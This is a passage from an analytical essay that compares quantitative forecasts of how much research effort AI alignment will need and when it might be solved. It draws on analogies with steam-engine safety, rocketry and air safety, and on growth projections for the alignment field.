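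This estimate depends on the headcount because *y* comes from a different problem. The chance is 28% if the work so far totals 3,600 researcher-years and 39% if it totals 27,000. The choice of *y* matters more. Counting only scientists and engineers lowers the rocketry total to about 600,000, which raises the middle estimate from 33% to 47%.

All of these figures are higher than Davidson's 18%, largely because of the upper limit. As effort approaches *y*, fewer possible levels of difficulty remain, so each further 1% of effort is more likely to solve the problem. In Davidson's model, each failure makes the next 1% less likely to succeed. Cotton-Barratt also discusses a third option, a Pareto distribution, where the chance per 1% stays constant, as in the Lindy rule for absolute effort. He prefers the version with limits partly because people may find it easier to judge how large a problem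 could plausibly be than to choose the shape of a Pareto curve.

But an upper limit is justified only if people are confident the problem will be solved by then. Nobody can be confident that 3.5 million researcher-years would be enough for alignment, since it may take more or be impossible. Setting aside a 20% probability for those cases lowers the 33% to 26%.

Cotton-Barratt describes other situations where the model fails. A project may require a lot of predictable work in addition to the part nobody understands, and it can't be finished until that work is done. Steam-engine safety was like this if boiler inspections are included, and alignment may need a similar amount of testing. Researchers may also see that a solution isn't close, which rules out success in the near future even though the formula allows it.

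The all-or-nothing assumption is also questionable for alignment, which could be a collection of smaller problems. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt considers fields with many problems whose difficulties vary widely and are mostly unrelated to the benefits of solving them. People tend to solve the easy ones first, so each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit. This doesn't hold if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. For that case, he recommends the single-problem model or a mixture of the two models. The main uncertainty in Dearnaley's forecast is also whether alignment has such a discovery.

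### Dearnaley's forecast by comparison

Dearnaley looks at what engineers had achieved in steam safety and rocketry after as much work as alignment has received, and asks whether alignment seems further along or further behind. He doesn't use a formula for the chance of success.

Dearnaley's low estimate of the work done on alignment so far is 3,600 person-years, which steam safety had received by around 1870. By then, engineers had improved the safety valve, physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, and boiler inspections had been under way for about a decade. Between 75 and 88% of the work remained, but it was becoming clear what a solution would involve. Dearnaley thinks an optimist could describe alignment this way, though many researchers would disagree. His high estimate is 27,000 person-years, by which point steam safety was nearly finished or already complete. Almost nobody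 would say that of alignment. He concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam safety.

The same amounts of work had brought rocketry to where it stood between 1945 and 1954. By 1945 the V-2 could fly 200 miles and explode. In 1954 the American Redstone test missile flew 200 miles and crashed. Most informed observers at the time would have said a crewed Moon landing was decades or generations away. Dearnaley feels that alignment is somewhat further along than rocketry was then, so it will probably take less work than Apollo.

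The argument for this second conclusion is weak. Part of his evidence is that investors are betting heavily that companies will be able to build and control AGI, while nobody was making a comparable bet on Moon rockets in 1954. But companies could build AGI without anyone being able to control it, and the investment mostly shows confidence in AI capabilities.

Dearnaley's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if he leaves out detailed, less conceptual work that AI systems might do under close supervision. His middle estimate of 10,000 person-years so far then implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000. His full range for past work widens this to 18,000–270,000. Most of that range is above his total for steam safety, and all of it is far below the total for Apollo, so his numbers are at least consistent with his conclusion.

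He then projects the work forward five years, to when he would like the problem to be solved. Cumulative effort will be about two and a half times as large if the field keeps growing at 20% a year, and about four times as large if growth rises to 50% immediately. The table extends his calculation to the point where the work would be complete.

| Share done now | After five years at 20% growth | Years to finish at 20% growth | After five years at 50% growth | Years to finish at 50% growth |
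|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 13 | 40% | 8 |
| 20% | 50% | 9 | 80% | 6 |

The work isn't finished within five years in any of these cases. Dearnaley therefore wants to more than double the field's growth rate and, if possible, slow AI development to allow more time. He thinks there are enough people for the field to grow that fast. Applications to MATS, which trains alignment researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to more than 1,220 for summer 2024. He believes the main constraint is funding.

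However, the projection assumes that new researchers add as much as existing ones. If crowding reduces their contribution and λ is 0.5, a field that is 10% done reaches 16% after five years at 20% growth and 18% at 50% growth. The faster hiring would then make almost no difference within Dearnaley's deadline. Hiring would help more if the new people could work on separate parts of the problem, as Apollo's engineers did.

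The projection also depends on what "10% done" means. If it means that people have done 10% of the necessary work, multiplying the total work done so far by 2.5 brings the share to 25%. But Dearnaley bases his estimate largely on how many earlier worries researchers have resolved. If each doubling of effort resolves about the same number of worries, as in Cotton-Barratt's companion essay, steady growth in effort leads to steady progress. The first 10% took 25 years, so at that pace another five years would add only about 2 percentage points.

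Some of the progress didn't come from alignment work. Researchers used to worry that programmers would have to specify human values by hand, which seemed hopeless because those values are so complex. Language models then learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text, although companies were training them for other reasons. Dearnaley counts such developments as lucky breaks. He also acknowledges that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it, so the more dangerous obstacle, getting it to care, remains. A forecast that scales progress with the number of researchers can't predict this kind of luck.

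### If alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough

Dearnaley's forecast would be much too optimistic if most alignment research turned out to be irrelevant to systems far smarter than people. Those who compare alignment to P versus NP hold this view. As Dearnaley describes it, alignment may need a breakthrough that nobody has thought of yet. In that case, the thousands of researcher-years already spent were at best a broad preliminary exploration, and may even have created false confidence.

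He considers this possible but unlikely. Safety engineers in most fields add one precaution after another, study the remaining failures and keep reducing the risk. He expects alignment to be more like air safety or nuclear safety than like cryptography, where a single discovery can matter enormously. He also questions the assumption that controlling a very intelligent system requires methods too complicated for it to understand. He understands how hormones such as oxytocin motivate him to care for his family, and he doesn't want to escape their influence. He adds that Google motivates very clever engineers with money, interesting work and a comfortable office.

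These examples show that an intelligent being can understand its motives and still keep them, but not how to give an AI system motives it would want to keep. Evolution and upbringing had shaped Dearnaley's values before he could examine them. The comparison with air safety also has a serious weakness, because investigators learn from crashes, and a first failure with a superintelligent system might leave nobody to learn from it. Dearnaley accepts that there is a dangerous gap between thinking a simple method may work and having tested it safely. He also allows that alignment may need a new body of theory, as air safety needed aerodynamics.

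The breakthrough view also changes the effort-based prior. If only foundational theory counts, the dedicated organisations in McAleese's survey have done about 300 researcher-years of work, and the groups that are still active have about 12 FTE in total. If they stay that size, their cumulative effort will rise by only about 40% in ten years, while that of the whole field grows nearly sevenfold. Davidson's method, starting from ten researcher-years in 2001 and keeping *N* at 100, then gives a 4% chance of a solution by 2036.

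That is less than a quarter of the 18% for all technical work, and below the 7% from calendar years alone. The forecast from the Lindy rule in absolute effort falls from 85% to 29%. The forecasts fall because theory has grown much more slowly than the rest of the field. If it had grown at the same rate, leaving out the other work would not have changed them. Dearnaley's impression is that MIRI, long the largest theory group, now concentrates more on persuading people to pause AI development.

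So an effort-based prior makes alignment look more promising than a time-based one only if the growing part of the field is doing relevant work. Someone who believes a breakthrough is missing should expect little from faster overall growth in the field, unless many of the new people go into theory. If the theory groups grew at 50% a year instead, they would have about 690 FTE after ten years, somewhat more than all the technical organisations had in 2025, and the 4% would become 20%. Even 20% may be too high. If Nate Soares is right that research leaders in this area mostly pursue separate directions, and that each direction takes decades to explore, most of the new theorists would still be early in their work in 2036.
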